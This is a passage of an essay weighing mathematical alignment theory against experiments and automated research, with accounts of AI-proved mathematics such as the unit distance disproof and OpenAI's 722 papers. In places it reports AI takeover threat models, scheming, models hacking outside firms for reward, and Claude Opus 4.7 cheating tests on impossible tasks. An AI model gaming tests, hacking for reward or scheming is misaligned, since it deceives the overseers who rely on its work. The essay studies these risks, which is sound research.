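One reply is that people who don't know when superintelligence will arrive should prepare for several dates. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 25, and theory has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Theory's overall chance is then 5.5%, nearly all from the later date. Practical methods and regulation might also control human-level AI for a decade or two before failing on superintelligence, and theory could mature in that time.

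Defenders of theory add that it can help before it is finished, by identifying problems for applied researchers to test for. In 2019, for example, MIRI's researchers described a trained system that only looks aligned, and applied teams now test for such systems. This is a good reason to have some theorists, but it doesn't show that their theorems will ever guarantee anything.

Kosoy argues that experiments can't replace theory, however little time is left. Someone who heated water from 20 to 90°C and plotted its volume would get a smooth curve, with no hint that the water boils at 100°C. AI systems might change as abruptly when they pass human ability, or developers might switch to a different algorithm. Kosoy says that people who rely on trends miss such changes. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study some properties of a future AI before anyone builds it.

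Irving saw a small example of this at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had a chatbot called Sparrow that answered factual questions without saying racist things. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it would write racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, and Irving says that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already expected good behaviour to carry over to larger models in 2018 or 2019. All the evidence on either side comes from models that people can still check. Kosoy's argument is also incomplete. Experiments can miss a cliff, but current theory may miss it too, since theory can lag behind observation, as it did with boiling water.

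Christiano thinks alignment needs a backup plan. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing methods to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. Methods of the same type may fail together. For instance, if every capable model learns to do whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the details of training will help. Detecting the problem wouldn't solve it either. Governments might delay further development, but he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, and researchers would spend it working in a crisis.

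He therefore wants people to do the slow thinking now. He doesn't expect to learn much by waiting for the failure, because he thinks an AI that hacks a company to earn reward differs only in scale from one that tries to take over a government. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its main goals. If that chance is independent of whether ARC's backup is needed, the backup would be both needed and ready in 2 to 3% of cases.

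Commenters challenged the 20–30% figure. One argued that it makes little sense to give today's methods a 70–80% chance of continuing to work when Christiano himself calls today's systems misaligned. Christiano answered that existing systems won't take over and that developers could push the same methods much harder. The commenter replied that most of what companies call alignment is reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of scaling. The commenter added that companies had taken weeks to notice that their models were hacking outside firms.

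Another commenter asked how the figure fitted with Christiano's view that a takeover is fairly likely even if existing methods could work. He replied that the figure is not his estimate of the chance of a takeover, although the two numbers happen to be similar. They could differ because developers might use a workable method badly, or because people might survive the failure of existing methods by finding new ones or agreeing not to build the AI.

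The figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, but if the first commenter is right, the need for a backup is even greater. Christiano's own answer weakens his case more, because if existing methods could work and developers are using them badly, better use of those methods might prevent more disasters than new theory would. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

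### What AI had proved by late 2026

A newer reply is that AI can do the mathematics faster. An early claim of this kind was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, hadn't known about those solutions.

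The next claim about an Erdős problem was much stronger. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture to 20 May 2026. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until its short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. In 1946 Erdős found a grid in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

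The model proved that for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. Mathematicians can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers in a particular number system, and the model replaced that system with a sequence of larger and larger ones.

Outsiders have checked this result thoroughly. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians give a simplified proof that they verified themselves (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Daniel Litt, had checked the original proof at OpenAI's request and was soon convinced. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, another of the nine, has since obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114. The best known upper bound on the exponent is 4/3. Ignoring constant factors, those exponents give about 1.2 million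 and 100 million pairs at unit distance for a million points.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reached the same central idea without internet access. However, its developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, and the output is a 22-page draft.

Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the human-verified version, was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof. He judges an argument's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously tried because Erdős believed the conjecture. Gowers suspects that the solution of a closely related problem, which brought unexpected new tools into the subject, would need many more hints. Litt says that well-known problems in his field usually need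 new theory, and that AI has had little effect there so far. Alignment theory probably has more in common with Litt's field than with the unit distance problem.

OpenAI then made a much larger claim when it announced, in September 2026, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that its model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

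On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI mathematics papers had machine-checkable proofs in Lean. Mathematicians still have to check the rest, and they have hundreds of papers to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI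 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that its own audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Proofs as a filter

Resolution plans to use this ability. AI systems can produce research faster than people can judge it, so Resolution needs ways to reject work that only looks like progress. It considers a proof worth a thousand experiments, and even an informal proof worth hundreds. Irving also thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a program can check a proof and AI systems do best at tasks where success can be clearly checked.

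Suppose AI systems suggest 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. An experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, so about 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones pass. If Resolution then asks for a proof, and this test is equally accurate, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones remain. The proof requirement raises the share of good ideas from 8% to nearly half.

This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 99 bad ideas passed the experiment because it measured the wrong thing, and the theorem's definition of safety has the same flaw. All 50 would pass again, along with about 5 of the others, so only 8 of the 63 surviving ideas would be good.

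### How automated alignment research could mislead people

Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of Resolution's founders, helped to write a detailed warning about automation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, assume that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They argue that the research could still persuade people to release a dangerous system:

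1. The aim of the research is to estimate the probability that the next, more capable AI is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitute tests and judge what the results mean for real use.
3. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake.
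4. Both are "fuzzy" tasks, with no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly in systematic ways. Some errors will therefore get past every reviewer.
5. AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Training an AI on people's approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Other mistakes may be ones that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
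6. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, a company might release the AI before anyone found them.
7. The agents therefore have to do fuzzy tasks well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do so.

To illustrate the third step, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 10%.

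The last step depends on problems with both leading training methods. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't check whether it has without a way to judge the harder tasks. Debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine answers to subquestions when the errors in those answers are correlated.

Current models do produce misleading work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. People caught that cheating, however, so the claim that they will miss later errors is still a prediction. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he says that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

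Automation also has to help alignment as much as it helps the people building more powerful AI. Griffin treats this as a key question in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. One of Carlsmith's readers points out that developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to measure progress in alignment. An AI that can quickly prove theorems for Resolution could also help an AI company quickly improve its successor.

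### Proving a theorem and choosing a definition

Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to treating an AI-written proof as evidence that a real system is safe, but only a weak objection to AI-written proofs themselves.

Alignment has few problems as clearly stated as the unit distance problem, which fits in one sentence and has had a clear meaning since 1946. An AI could have proved the first draft of ARC's conjecture immediately, but the theorem would have been worthless because that draft let an explanation simply state the answer. Even GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound depended on people stating the problem first.

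Faster proofs can still help people to choose definitions, because people often discover that a definition is bad by working out what follows from it. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work goes into definitions. If a result needs two months of work on definitions and ten on proofs, instant proofs would make the work six times as fast, but if it needs six months of each, they would only double the speed.

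AI may also learn to choose definitions. Gowers guesses that it will soon reach a high level at formulating them and building theories. Resolution believes that machines can acquire this kind of judgement, but that the best human researchers still have more of it. Irving's forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon also depends on AI acquiring judgement, so once AI can choose good definitions, little time might remain to use them before superintelligence. If his forecast is right, theorists' best opportunity is the period when AI can prove what they state but they still have to decide what to state.
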